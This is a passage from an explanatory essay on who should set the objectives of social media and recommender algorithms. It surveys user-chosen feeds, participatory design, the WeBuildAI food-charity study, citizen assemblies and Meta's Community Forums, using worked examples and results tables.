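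These figures probably understate use among regular users, because people can read a feed without liking it and many accounts are dormant. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) reports direct usage records for one feed, which shows posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows. It averaged 1,029 users a day between March and September 2025. About half of those who got past its introductory notices barely returned after the first week, but the rest were using it almost as often 16 weeks later. A custom feed can evidently keep a committed audience, though in this case a small one.

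This fits Stray's prediction that most people will leave most settings alone. Bluesky should be a good place for user choice, because its developers promote choice as a central feature. Stray concluded that the defaults themselves must promote well-being, which again raises the question of who sets them. Companies also have a reason to favour an engaging default. El Malki and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which Meta gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

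Independent feeds also depend on volunteers, who put in most of the time and pay most of the server costs, according to Zhou and colleagues' interviews with 24 creators and two developers of feed-building tools. Most of the creators' feeds simply match keywords, and some creators didn't fully understand their own filters. Creators also lack Bluesky's detailed data on user behaviour, so it is hard for them to tell whether a change has improved a feed.

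### When good choices add up badly

Stray argues that even if everyone set their own feed, and every feed did exactly what its user asked, the outcome could still be bad for the community.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people who all use the same platform, keeping dull posts about council meetings in a feed lowers a resident's enjoyment by 3 points. But each extra reader helps the local reporter stay in business and makes officials a little more careful, which is worth 0.01 points to every resident, including that reader.

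| | Everyone else keeps council posts | Everyone else removes them |
|---|---|---|
| A resident keeps them | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0.01 − 3 = −2.99 |
| A resident removes them | 9.99 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, each resident gains 2.99 points by removing the council posts. If everyone removes them, they all end up with 0 when they could have had 7. Better controls make this more likely, because residents can remove these posts without losing anything else. A satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal the problem, since each resident would truthfully say their feed had improved.

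The example assumes that people consider only their own benefit. Some residents would keep the posts out of a sense of duty, and people in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' experiment gave more weight to values concerned with others. But wanting to see caring posts is different from accepting a duller feed for the town's sake. Stray cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work to argue that individual action produces shared goods only if social norms develop alongside it. Giving each user a settings page does little to create such norms.

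In this town, adding up everyone's well-being would at least show the loss, but in other cases the total can rise while the community suffers. If a change makes 100 residents 5 points worse off by spreading insults about their neighbourhood, and makes the other 900 residents 1 point better off, the total goes up by 400. Stray warns that totals can hide this kind of harm to a particular group or place. He also notes that polarisation and tolerance concern relations between people, so measures of each individual's well-being don't capture them. People who don't use the product, like the residents in the driving-directions example, have no feed to adjust.

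Kolluri and colleagues worry about another collective effect, in which users amplify only the values that match their politics and see less of everyone else's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can move a value from what is typical in the population, or adding widely appreciated posts that express opposing values. Either could help, but somebody would have to decide how strict the limit should be, and individual choice was supposed to make that kind of collective decision unnecessary.

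### Feeds that a community shares

The best reply to these objections is that people can choose a feed without building it, and can choose it together. Threads users can already repost someone else's "Dear Algo" request to apply it to their own feed. Kolluri and colleagues propose a "marketplace of values", where a community could publish a ranking that reflects its priorities and individuals could adjust it. In *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) suggest communal feeds and a daily ballot on temporary priorities, such as showing more local news. The marketplace, communal feeds and ballot have not yet been trialled.

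A shared feed could do the most good as a community's default. Suppose the imaginary town adopts one that includes council posts, and 800 residents keep it while 200 opt out. Everyone gains 8 points from the better-run council, but the 800 lose 3 of them to reading dull posts. Each resident would still do better by opting out, but everyone is better off than when nobody read about the council. People's tendency to keep defaults weakens the case for individual controls, but here it protects the town from the worse result that residents' separate choices would produce.

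On Bluesky, the creator of a shared feed usually decides what goes into it. Most of the creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as building a community, and some gave members a role. One science feed has moderators for particular fields, and another feed lets anyone add a post by replying to it with a keyword. But these creators may be unusually involved. In about two-thirds of all the feeds, none of the latest posts (up to 500 per feed) came from the creator, and interviewees who saw their job as supplying content didn't ask subscribers for feedback. A subscriber who dislikes a feed's rules can switch to another feed, but usually can't vote to change the rules.

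## The people affected design the objective together

Participatory design would let subscribers help write a feed's rules, along with non-subscribers whom the feed affects. A musician can't adjust the settings in a listener's app, but could join the group that decides how much exposure the app gives to new artists. Ekstrand and colleagues call this approach participatory recommendation: users, creators and other stakeholders form a team with the engineers to decide what the system is for, how it should work and whether it is good enough to launch. They recommend this for all recommenders, but especially for those meant to do social good, because designers who work alone may impose an idea of the good that the community doesn't share.

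### From defining the problem to reviewing the system

The team starts with the problem, before anyone assumes a recommender is the solution. On a music service, listeners may want to know when their favourite artists release something, artists may want their new songs to compete with their old hits, and the company has to make a profit. Engineers will often draw up the first invitation list, so Ekstrand and colleagues suggest asking the early participants who is missing. Some projects could also begin outside a company, for example when an artists' collective wants a recommender to help customers find its members' work.

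Focus groups may be enough at this stage. Participation goes beyond consultation when the same people stay on to help with the design. They decide which items the system can recommend and which get priority, what data it may use, and how users and creators can opt out. Engineers advise on feasibility and possible side effects, but they don't make the final decision. If goals conflict, the team might rank them, provided that its members agree on the ranking themselves rather than accept the designers' ranking.

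Sharing the choice of metrics is harder, because many metrics are statistical and even experienced designers find them hard to interpret. Participants can still look through their own recommendations and say what is missing, and they can help decide which results in a field trial would count as success. Even so, Ekstrand and colleagues require that in full co-production, stakeholders have as much authority as the designers to decide whether the evaluation justifies a launch. After the launch, the team keeps reviewing the system and can propose improvements or ask for parts of it to be removed.

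The closest existing work on metrics concerns fairness. Ekstrand and colleagues describe focus groups in which researchers led by Smith showed social media creators and dating-app users fairness measures written by designers, and encouraged them to formalise their own. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) is about Kiva, a platform for small loans, where the recommender influences which borrowers a lender sees and therefore who gets funded. In earlier interviews, Kiva's employees had expressed a wide range of ideas about what fairness would mean there. Engineers who turn such ideas into formulas can lose details that seemed too obvious to mention, which is a good reason to check the formulas with the people who had the ideas.

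Most of this is still a plan. Ekstrand and colleagues say that researchers have yet to develop many of the necessary methods, including evaluation techniques that non-experts can use. Their support comes from participatory design in other fields and from interviews and focus groups, and they have no example of a large platform whose recommender was designed this way.

### Putting a community's metric into a company

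Stray approached the same problem from the company's side in 2020. Companies already manage by metrics, so he proposed a process for using a community's metric where Facebook and YouTube had used their own.

The first step is to identify the community. It could be every user, the residents of one city or the members of a profession, and it could include people who don't use the product. Each definition is a choice about who counts, and Stray wants the company to make that choice explicit before it changes anything.

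The company and the community then choose a metric. Stray thinks involvement may matter most at this step, because the metric turns a general concern into a specific problem for engineers to solve. They could start from an existing framework such as the OECD's Better Life Index, which combines statistics like the employment rate with survey answers like whether people feel safe walking alone at night. Many existing measures will be too expensive to collect or too remote from the company's product, so the community may need a new one. The community also has to check that the measure captures its concern, since a measure of polarisation could fall because a minority had stopped speaking.

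Next, the metric becomes a performance target for the team that runs the system, and engineers either add it to the algorithm's objective or use it to judge wider changes to the product. The team target is useful because it allows solutions that no formula would produce. A new term in the objective can only reorder the personalised ranking, whereas a team responsible for well-being might replace that ranking with a chronological list.

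Finally, the company evaluates the effect on people's lives and adjusts the metric if necessary. It can compare users with non-users before and after a change, though Stray knew of no published example. People change their behaviour once a measure becomes a target, so the community has to stay involved after the metric is chosen. The company has to be open throughout, since outsiders can't take part in decisions they don't know about.

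One of Stray's examples is an online shop that ranks products partly by their carbon footprint, because emissions affect many people who never shop there. The shop could estimate the footprints of millions of products from a much smaller database. Its managers would then probably test the idea on past sales. The test would show lower profits, because any departure from the most profitable ranking must reduce them if everyone behaves as before. But customers might prefer a shop that shows them greener options, and suppliers might start to offer more of them. Stray notes that organic food is 22–35% more profitable worldwide than conventional food, although it usually costs more to produce. The organic market shows why a test on past sales can't establish whether low-carbon ranking would be profitable, though it doesn't show that it would be.

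Stray's process leaves managers in charge of running the system, while Ekstrand and colleagues would have the people affected share in the decision to launch it. Neither proposal explains exactly how a group of people with different priorities arrives at a set of numbers. Stray pointed to an experiment at a food charity for that explanation.

### Building a model of each participant

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from donors such as grocery shops, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees called dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and on a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to help, but somebody had to decide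 how much a recipient's need should count against the length of the drive.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI* (2019), asked the people involved to decide. Twenty-three participants began: three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donors. Fifteen completed all their individual sessions, four or five each over a year. The researchers paid participants $10 an hour.

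The algorithm could use eight factors, which the researchers took from earlier interviews with stakeholders:

- the travel time between donor and recipient
- the number of clients the recipient serves
- access to healthy food in the clients' neighbourhood
- the neighbourhood's median income
- its poverty rate
- the number of weeks since the recipient's last donation
- the number of donations it had received in the past three months
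- whether the food was a common type, such as bread, or an uncommon one, such as meat

The researchers kept the factors that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data. They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have led participants to guess at the clients' race, gender or age.

In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions by choosing which of two randomly generated recipients should get the donation. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum to that person's choices, like the one platforms use to score posts but with the eight factors in place of predicted responses. The sum gives each recipient's utility, meaning its value according to that participant.

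Suppose a volunteer's weights are −1 for travel time and 2 for poverty, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A nearby pantry with a travel time of 0.2 and a poverty rate of 0.3 scores −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4. A more distant shelter with a travel time of 0.7 and a poverty rate of 0.6 scores −0.7 + 1.2 = 0.5, so the model predicts that the volunteer will choose the shelter.

People aren't perfectly consistent, so in the model the value a person sees in an option varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve centred on the option's utility. The volunteer would therefore choose the shelter only slightly more often than the pantry, but would almost always choose it if the gap in utility were large. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best explain all of that person's answers. Lee and colleagues also tried more complicated models, including neural networks, but the linear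 one predicted the answers best and was the easiest to explain.

In the second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 paired questions to retrain their models. In the third session, they compared the trained model with the handwritten rules, without being told at first which was which, and picked the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten of the 15 picked the trained model.

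For the 14 people with complete results, the trained models correctly predicted an average of 83% of the answers to 50 new questions, compared with 78% for the handwritten rules. Timing may explain part of the difference, since many people retrained their model after writing their rules and had refined their views in between. The trained models also did poorly for some people. One volunteer's model was right only 56% of the time, barely better than chance, while her own rules were right 80% of the time.

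### The method changed the answers

The two methods sometimes produced different priorities for the same person. One staff member thought about daily operations when she answered the paired questions, and her model gave a lot of weight to travel time. When she wrote rules, she favoured recipients in areas with low incomes and high poverty. She chose the trained model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice, though she liked that writing rules made her think beyond her operational habits.

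Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules encourages abstract and idealistic thinking, while paired choices bring real organisations and constraints to mind. Several participants found the paired choices emotional, and one volunteer called writing the rules "robotic". It isn't obvious which way of thinking a community should use to choose an objective. One man from a recipient organisation kept the rules he had written, even though they predicted only 76% of his answers and the trained model predicted 90%. He believed that policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions, so he took the mismatch as a reason to distrust his answers.

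If this effect is general, whoever chooses the elicitation method has some influence over the objective, even if every participant answers honestly. Lee and colleagues handled this well by using both methods and showing people where the results disagreed. Some participants worked out what they thought only by going back and forth between the two. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided when writing rules that size shouldn't matter. But this took several hours per person, and a platform that asked each user a few paired questions would collect answers without giving users the chance to reconsider them.

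### How the models vote

When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks the eligible recipients, and the software combines the rankings using the Borda rule. If there are *m* options, each model gives *m* − 1 points to its first choice, *m* − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for its last. The option with the most points wins. Lee and colleagues give an example with three options and two voters, where one voter ranks them *a*, *b*, *c* and the other ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. Option *b* wins with 3 points, while *a* gets 2 and *c* gets 1.

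| Option | Points from voter 1 | Points from voter 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *b* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Option *b* wins because neither voter ranks it last, while voter 2 ranks *a* last. The Borda rule uses the whole ranking and always produces a result, whereas some majority methods can produce a cycle with no winner, though Borda has weaknesses too. Participants mostly liked it, and a few called it democratic unprompted. But three of them had trouble thinking of an alternative, so this is weak evidence that participants preferred Borda to other voting rules.

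Participants also decided how many votes each group should get. All but one thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the smallest or joint smallest share, because donors have nothing more to do with the food once it leaves their premises.

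These weights can change the outcome. If voter 1 stands for the staff and voter 2 for the donors, *a* gets 46 × 2 = 92 points and *b* gets (46 × 1) + (11 × 2) = 68, so *a* wins. If voter 2 stands for the recipient organisations instead, *a* still gets 92 points but *b* gets 46 + (24 × 2) = 94, so *b* wins.

Members of each group split its votes equally, so each of the three employees had about 15 votes out of 100 and each of the eight representatives of recipient organisations had 3. The participants chose this division themselves, though it falls short of the equal say that co-production requires on Ekstrand and colleagues' scale. Most of them reasoned that the staff ran the operation and understood the whole of it. That is sensible at a charity whose mission everyone shares. A platform's engineers also know their system best, but users would have more reason to worry about giving nearly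 half the votes to a company that profits from the result.

A dispatcher, not the algorithm, makes the final decision. The dispatcher sees the 12 highest-ranked recipients, with each one's score and how each group of stakeholders ranked it, and picks one. Nearly all participants approved of this, since a dispatcher might know something that isn't in the data.

### What the collective algorithm achieved

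Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations the charity handled over five months in 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation receives them all.

| | Dispatchers | Collective algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the lower half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
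| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The staff had worried that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives, but the median drive became about 11% shorter. The choices that were convenient for busy dispatchers evidently weren't always the ones with the shortest drives. The researchers attribute some of the inequality to memory, because dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had used recently.

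So the dispatchers were a fairly easy benchmark to beat. Choosing recipients at random from those open and able to take the food produced an even more equal distribution, with a Gini index of 32. Participation deserves more credit for directing food to poorer areas, since the dispatchers' choices had roughly followed the make-up of the recipients as a whole. But the staff might have achieved much the same with their own algorithm, and the researchers didn't build one for comparison. The results also come from a simulation in which every recipient accepts the food and every trip has a driver.

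The study is better evidence for another part of the instrumental case, that people know things about themselves that designers get wrong. The staff had assumed volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied a lot, and some gave the recipient's need as much weight as travel time. One employee concluded that she had probably been hearing only from people who complained.

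As for the political case, every participant said that the charity's openness to different groups improved their trust in it and in the algorithm. The participants had volunteered for the study and spent hours with friendly researchers, so a broader public might respond less favourably. Showing people each other's models also lowered one volunteer's trust in the organisation, because she found that the staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most, such as poverty and food access. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to make it.

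The people who ate the food had no vote, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons, and that most of them didn't know where their food came from. All but one of the participants were white, and all 16 who answered a demographic survey had attended college. The researchers planned to recruit clients and members of minorities for the next version. Even a charity with a few hundred recipient organisations couldn't easily reach the people it existed to serve, and platforms would have the same difficulty with non-users.

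### Projects closer to platforms

In the food project, participants' models went directly into the algorithm. Lee and colleagues call this direct participation and contrast it with mediated participation, in which people give their views and designers decide what to do with them. Recent projects on recommenders and platforms have mostly used mediated participation.

The Slovak research institute KInIT ran the HERMES project with an e-commerce company. KInIT's *Project HERMES* explains that researchers sorted stakeholders by how strongly the recommender affected their values and how much influence they had over its design, then deliberately invited people with high stakes and little influence. Participants rated 31 values on a five-point scale and discussed the resulting conflicts in three-hour workshops. The researchers then turned values into norms, norms into design requirements, and requirements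 into technical solutions. For example, autonomy might lead to the norm that people should control what the system assumes about them, and then to a page where they can edit their profile.

Business staff emphasised the company's goals, outsiders emphasised users' well-being and effects on society, and developers preferred values, such as transparency, that they could turn into technical features. These differences are some evidence that designers who work alone will miss certain concerns, although each group's view also closely matched its job.

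Kompan (2026), in *D2.1 Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS*, lists the 23 solutions that emerged, including an incognito mode, a "less like this" button, simple explanations, and statistics to detect whether any group is at a disadvantage. Kompan applied the checklist to the travel site Booking.com, which met six items and failed eight. He marked the other nine as not available, and notes that some items can't be judged without inside knowledge of the system. Those nine include whether the site uses sensitive information to profile vulnerable people and whether it disadvantages any group, so outsiders could check visible features such as buttons more easily than how the system treats people.

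The checklist doesn't specify how much one value should count against another. It includes novelty and diversity but gives them no weights, so a company could adopt all 23 items and still rank products mainly by expected sales. The workshops produced useful requirements for a better product, but these are only part of an objective. Engineers who want to balance several objectives also can't rely fully on published methods. KInIT examined five publications on the subject and found that shared code had spread errors from one to another.

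Researchers in Austria came closer to changing what counts as success. For *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (2025), Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald held one-hour discussions with five groups of five people about a recommender for Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 680,000 medieval charters. The groups included archivists, developers, researchers and publishers. Most of them strongly rejected popularity as a reason to recommend a document, and one pointed out that a charter nobody had looked at for 150 years might be especially interesting. The team responded with metrics such as how evenly recommendations cover the contributing archives, and how often recommended documents appear in publications and teaching materials.

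Such metrics would reward a system very differently from clicks. But the researchers wrote the metrics from values the participants supplied, and nobody has yet used them to build a recommender. The participants also disagreed on whether to give every collection equal exposure or favour the best documents. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues propose tracking the balance between such priorities with a weighted measure of satisfaction, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

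### The Discord pilot

Discord, a chat platform popular with video game players, opened part of its development work to outsiders in a pilot with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation. The pilot covered the models that detect bullying and harassment, particularly among teenagers. These models are used for moderation rather than for ranking a feed, but they need a definition of harassment, and the people who write it make a value judgement much as the people who set ranking weights do.

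ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) describes sessions held between June 2024 and February 2025 in Amsterdam, Lisbon, San Francisco and Taipei, and online with young people. Foundations paid for ECNL's work, while Discord covered direct costs such as participants' travel and compensation. In *Designing safer player spaces with AI*, Discord reports hearing that a team of players may bond through talk that sounds aggressive to an outsider, and that teenagers' slang changes weekly and can reverse a message's meaning through sarcasm. A model trained on last year's messages could easily misread both.

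Access to the right staff seems to have helped. ECNL and SocietyInside's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) credits the backing of Discord's chief legal officer and direct contact with its engineers, who could talk frankly about technical constraints. Outside groups more often meet only a company's public policy team. Holding the sessions before Discord had fixed its designs gave participants more room to influence them, but also less to respond to, because there was no finished product to criticise.

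The same framework calls for a move from consultation towards shared ownership at every stage, and the pilot didn't get that far. ECNL says it could only make recommendations. It reports that its input influenced several product areas but doesn't name a specific change. Discord wrote after the sessions that it was still reviewing the findings. Without a list of what the company accepted and rejected, participants can't show that their time made a difference, and critics could call the project token participation.

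### Citizens score the news

A different approach is to ask many people for one kind of judgement. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO uses a mobile app to ask thousands of audience members a day about the public value of programmes they have watched, and gives their answers a weight in its recommender. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) proposes extending this to Australian news and asking a representative sample of citizens, including people who wouldn't have chosen to read the articles.

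The plan starts with every article that News.com.au, a popular news site, publishes in a month. Software describes each headline by features such as how many people look up the names in it on Wikipedia, how emotional its wording is and how surprising its combination of words is. It then groups similar articles. Members of a national survey panel rate a sample from every group on how much each article interests them personally and how well it serves the public interest. A model learns which features go with high ratings and estimates scores for unrated articles. A recommender can then use those scores to re-rank articles.

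Separating personal interest from public interest improves on asking users whether they are satisfied. A resident of the invented town could tell Meese and Herbertson's panel that a story about a council meeting is boring but important, and the system could then give the story some weight in everybody's feed.

The step from rated to unrated articles looks weaker, because the features describe how much attention a headline is likely to attract. An important report on water quality may name nobody famous and use no emotional words, so the model might give it the same low score as other dull headlines. A language model that reads the whole article could probably do better, but the researchers would have to check its scores against citizens' ratings. Meese and Herbertson had not yet run the survey when they described the method, so the method's accuracy was still unknown.

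Citizens would also have only partial control, because the researchers give them a short description of the public interest and a set of aspects to rate, drawn partly from Australian legislation. At NPO, the audience supplies the scores, but the broadcaster wrote the question and controls how much the scores count. These arrangements involve far more people than the food project but require far less from each person. No project has yet involved as many people as NPO while giving them the hours of reflection that led some of the food charity's participants to change their minds.

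### Starting small

Ekstrand and colleagues think that participatory recommendation will have to start with small systems for well-defined uses. One of their examples is a tool to help teachers find reading material for pupils. In interviews, teachers said that ordinary search engines often sent them to paywalled texts, and they wanted to filter by reading level and match texts to the curriculum. Teachers know which texts work in their classrooms, so they could help set the tool's training objective and judge its results, as well as comment on its layout.

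A global platform can't fit representatives of all its users, sellers and bystanders into a workshop of manageable size. Ekstrand and colleagues therefore expect global designs to combine approaches from many local projects. They add that a healthy market of small and medium-sized platforms might be good for society anyway.

The methods should transfer fairly well between projects. A platform could combine paired choices with handwritten rules, or ask participants who is missing. Participants' attention would be a constraint. The food project used only eight factors, far fewer than the weights in X's ranking formula, and Lee and colleagues say that algorithms with hundreds of factors would need new ways to explain and combine them.

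One community's objective may not suit another. Historians want charters that everyone else has ignored, while someone choosing a film to discuss with friends may reasonably want a popular one. Averaging the two groups' weights could produce a ranking that suits neither. Local designs could instead stay separate but connected. Cheng and colleagues describe "stream networks", in which people curate streams of cultural items and control the algorithms their stream uses to draw selectively on others. A billion people would not have to agree on a single objective for such a platform, but communities would still need common rules for what passes between them.

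The food charity was also an unusually favourable place to try the method. Its staff invited participation because they were unsure how to balance need against distance, whereas a platform's managers usually have a revenue target to guide such trade-offs. The participants agreed which way almost every factor should count, including that poorer areas should come first, and argued mainly about how much weight to give each. Lee and colleagues say they don't know how the method would work among people with polarised opinions, and suggest such groups might need to deliberate in public before their models are used to vote.

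## A random sample deliberates on behalf of everyone

A platform assembly draws its members from the population by lottery, so it doesn't depend on finding people who already care about the issue. Between a hundred and several thousand people learn about a question, discuss it in small groups and recommend an answer for everyone else. They may disagree sharply at the start, so the method might suit the polarised questions that Lee and colleagues weren't sure their own method could handle.

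Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, makes the case for such assemblies in the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy*. He argues that either executives or governments now settle the hard questions, and that the public has reason to distrust both. Executives are unelected, and governments may use power over speech to entrench themselves. Some governments are also constitutionally barred from regulating speech. Ovadya thinks executives might be glad to hand over some of these decisions, because every option will anger somebody powerful and they would rather not take the blame.

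He is sceptical of other ways to involve the public. Facebook's earlier votes on its policies drew very few voters. Separate settings for each user can't deal with harms to a whole community, such as those from the council posts in the invented town. People drawn to extremism also often seek out the content that others would filter out.

Members of an assembly get payment, time and evidence. They have little money or reputation at stake in the company's success, and they don't have to win re-election. They also match the population's demographics, so most outsiders can find a member with a background like their own. Ovadya expects this combination to produce a "people's mandate" that neither executives nor governments can claim. He points to similar bodies that considered abortion in Ireland, nuclear power in South Korea and climate policy in France. These are good evidence that ordinary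 people can work through a hard question, but weaker evidence that an assembly could give a company a mandate, because the governments of those countries also answered to voters.

### Putting a ranking question to an assembly

Ovadya lists "What should recommendation engines reward?" among the questions somebody has to decide, but his worked example is political advertising on Facebook. The same procedure could have settled Facebook's choice in 2020 between a stronger and a weaker demotion of posts that users would call "bad for the world".

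The company first gives an independent organisation that runs assemblies a fixed sum and a question: how strongly should Facebook demote these posts, if stronger demotion means fewer visits? It also makes a commitment in advance. Ovadya suggests it could promise to carry out any recommendation that wins more than 70% of the vote, to explain in detail why it rejects any that wins more than 50%, or both.

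The organisers then invite users in the country to enter a lottery, perhaps along with non-users whom the platform affects. A simple lottery would over-represent the groups keenest to take part, so the organisers stratify it, which means reserving places for each group in proportion to its share of the population. Suppose 2,000 people enter for 100 places, and only 200 of them are over 65, although over-65s make up 20% of the population. The organisers reserve 20 places for them, which gives each older entrant a 1 in 10 chance of a place, compared with about 1 in 22 for everyone else. The organisers can also stratify by gender, education and region, and for this question they might include how often people use Facebook.

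Members spend one to three weekends learning about the subject from people with competing views. In this case, they might hear from Facebook's engineers, outside researchers and publishers who expect to lose readers. The most important evidence would be the company's tests, which measure how much objectionable content each version removes from people's feeds and how many visits Facebook loses as a result. Only Facebook has those figures, so the organisers would need an independent expert to check them.

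Members spend at least one more weekend in discussions led by trained facilitators, and they can amend the options. A group might notice that people could call an accurate report of a massacre "bad for the world", and propose an exception for news. A one-question survey gives respondents no chance to raise this problem.

Suppose 74% vote for the stronger demotion with that exception, and 58% want Facebook to publish the demotion's effects every year. If Facebook made both of Ovadya's promises, it must adopt the demotion and either publish the effects or explain why it won't.

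Ovadya thinks the whole process could take less than three months. That is too short to reveal the slowest effects of a ranking change, so the assembly might have to meet again. The assembly would also leave engineers a lot to decide. A hundred people can judge whether a cleaner feed is worth fewer visits, but they would have little basis for choosing the exact probability at which a demotion should start.

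### Deliberative polls

Meta has mostly used a related method, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin created in 1988. Alice Siu, who works with Fishkin at Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes it in an essay in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues. Organisers survey a random sample, then invite people to an event lasting at least a day. Participants get briefing materials that an advisory committee has checked for balance. They discuss a fixed list of proposals in groups of about ten, and each group sends questions to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards, everyone answers the survey again in private.

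The result is an estimate of what a population would think if it had the time and information. Participants don't draft recommendations or vote as a body. A control group often answers both surveys without deliberating, which helps separate the effect of the discussion from that of other events in the meantime.

Governments have used the method for serious decisions. Since 2017, Mongolian law has required a national deliberative poll before parliament amends the constitution.

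### What Meta has asked

Meta calls its exercises Community Forums. By June 2026, it had listed six of them, and none of their main questions was about what a feed should optimise for.

| Forum | Participants | Countries | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate misinformation, 2022 | 257 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | What to do about misleading climate posts that fact-checkers can't debunk |
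| Bullying in virtual reality, December 2022 | 6,488 | 32 countries | How far platform owners should protect people in virtual spaces |
| Generative AI, October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | What principles should guide how chatbots treat users |
| Generative AI, October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | How AI agents should personalise their help |
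| AI agents, November 2025 | 503 | India, United States | How people should use AI agents |
| Wearables, November 2025 | 550 | India, United States | How expectations of privacy are changing, and who should set the rules |

The climate pilots came closest to addressing ranking. Meta ran them with the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), an advisory company. Facebook users met in three online assemblies over three days and voted on four options. Meta could inform users (for example, by labelling the posts), reduce the posts' spread (for example, by downranking them), prohibit the posts, or do nothing. Informing users was the most popular option in all five countries. Participants generally opposed downranking because they thought it would reduce discussion of the topic.

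Demoting one kind of post is a much narrower matter than deciding what Facebook's feed should reward. BIT acknowledges that it didn't tell participants how effective each option was likely to be, so they had to compare labels with downranking without knowing whether labels work. BIT describes people with very different views of climate change finding common ground on labels, but gives no before-and-after figures.

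Meta (2022) said that the results had "helped inform" its approach. The company told BIT that it was applying the lessons in several projects, including a search tool called Climate Info Finder and an expansion of its Climate Science Center. Both give users information, as participants had wanted. But by 2025 neither appeared in Meta's public documentation, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2025).

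The forum on virtual reality was far larger. Brent Harris, Meta's vice-president of governance, announced plans for nearly 6,000 participants and promised to publish a response to their "non-binding recommendations" (Harris, in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*). More than 6,300 people took part and considered 56 proposals, many of them about members-only spaces, where people may want both privacy and protection. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab* gives the share in favour before and after the discussions.

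| Proposal for members-only spaces | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platform owners should have access to video capture | 59% | 71% |
| Where bullying is repeated, make the space less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Where bullying is repeated, require the creator to take a moderation course | 67% | 78% |
| Where bullying is repeated, warn users as they enter | 76% | 85% |
| Where bullying is repeated, remove the space | 39% | 43% |

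The percentages make the changes look larger than they were. Average support for video capture rose from 6.8 to 7.3 on a 0-to-10 scale, so many of the new supporters may have moved only slightly. Most participants wanted to make abusive spaces less visible, but the climate assemblies opposed doing the same to misleading posts. People's views on demotion seem to depend on what the platform is demoting, so we can't infer from either result how participants would want a whole feed ranked.

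Meta credits this forum with a "direct role" in mute assist, an automatic speech detection tool that it offers to creators in its virtual world. Participants had discussed speech detection, so the connection is plausible. But the tool works in public worlds, and Meta had chosen the forum's topic to get advice on closed worlds.

The 2023 forum put 38 proposals to participants over a weekend. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report that people became more opposed to chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user. After deliberation, support ranged from 25% in Germany to 38% in Spain. Between 78% and 88% supported a version in which users would know and could delete their history. Another proposal was for chatbots to use people's online activity to personalise what they get, as recommenders already do. Brazilians favoured this by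 65% to 20%, while Germans opposed it by 50% to 32%.

The control group makes it possible to estimate how much of a shift came from deliberating. In the United States, average support for using past conversations without telling users fell from 5.11 to 4.15 on the ten-point scale. It also fell in the control group, from 5.14 to 4.77, so deliberation accounts for about 0.6 points of the drop. Across 36 measures in four countries, Chang and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two groups' changes in 30 of 144 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation therefore changed some opinions but had no detectable effect on most of the averages. They reasonably point out that an opinion is more useful to a decision-maker if people still hold it after hearing the arguments against it.

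*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) said only that Meta's teams had been reviewing the findings. Two years later, Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* stated that the findings had helped shape some of the company's "most foundational choices" in designing generative AI products, but this claim is too general for an outsider to check.

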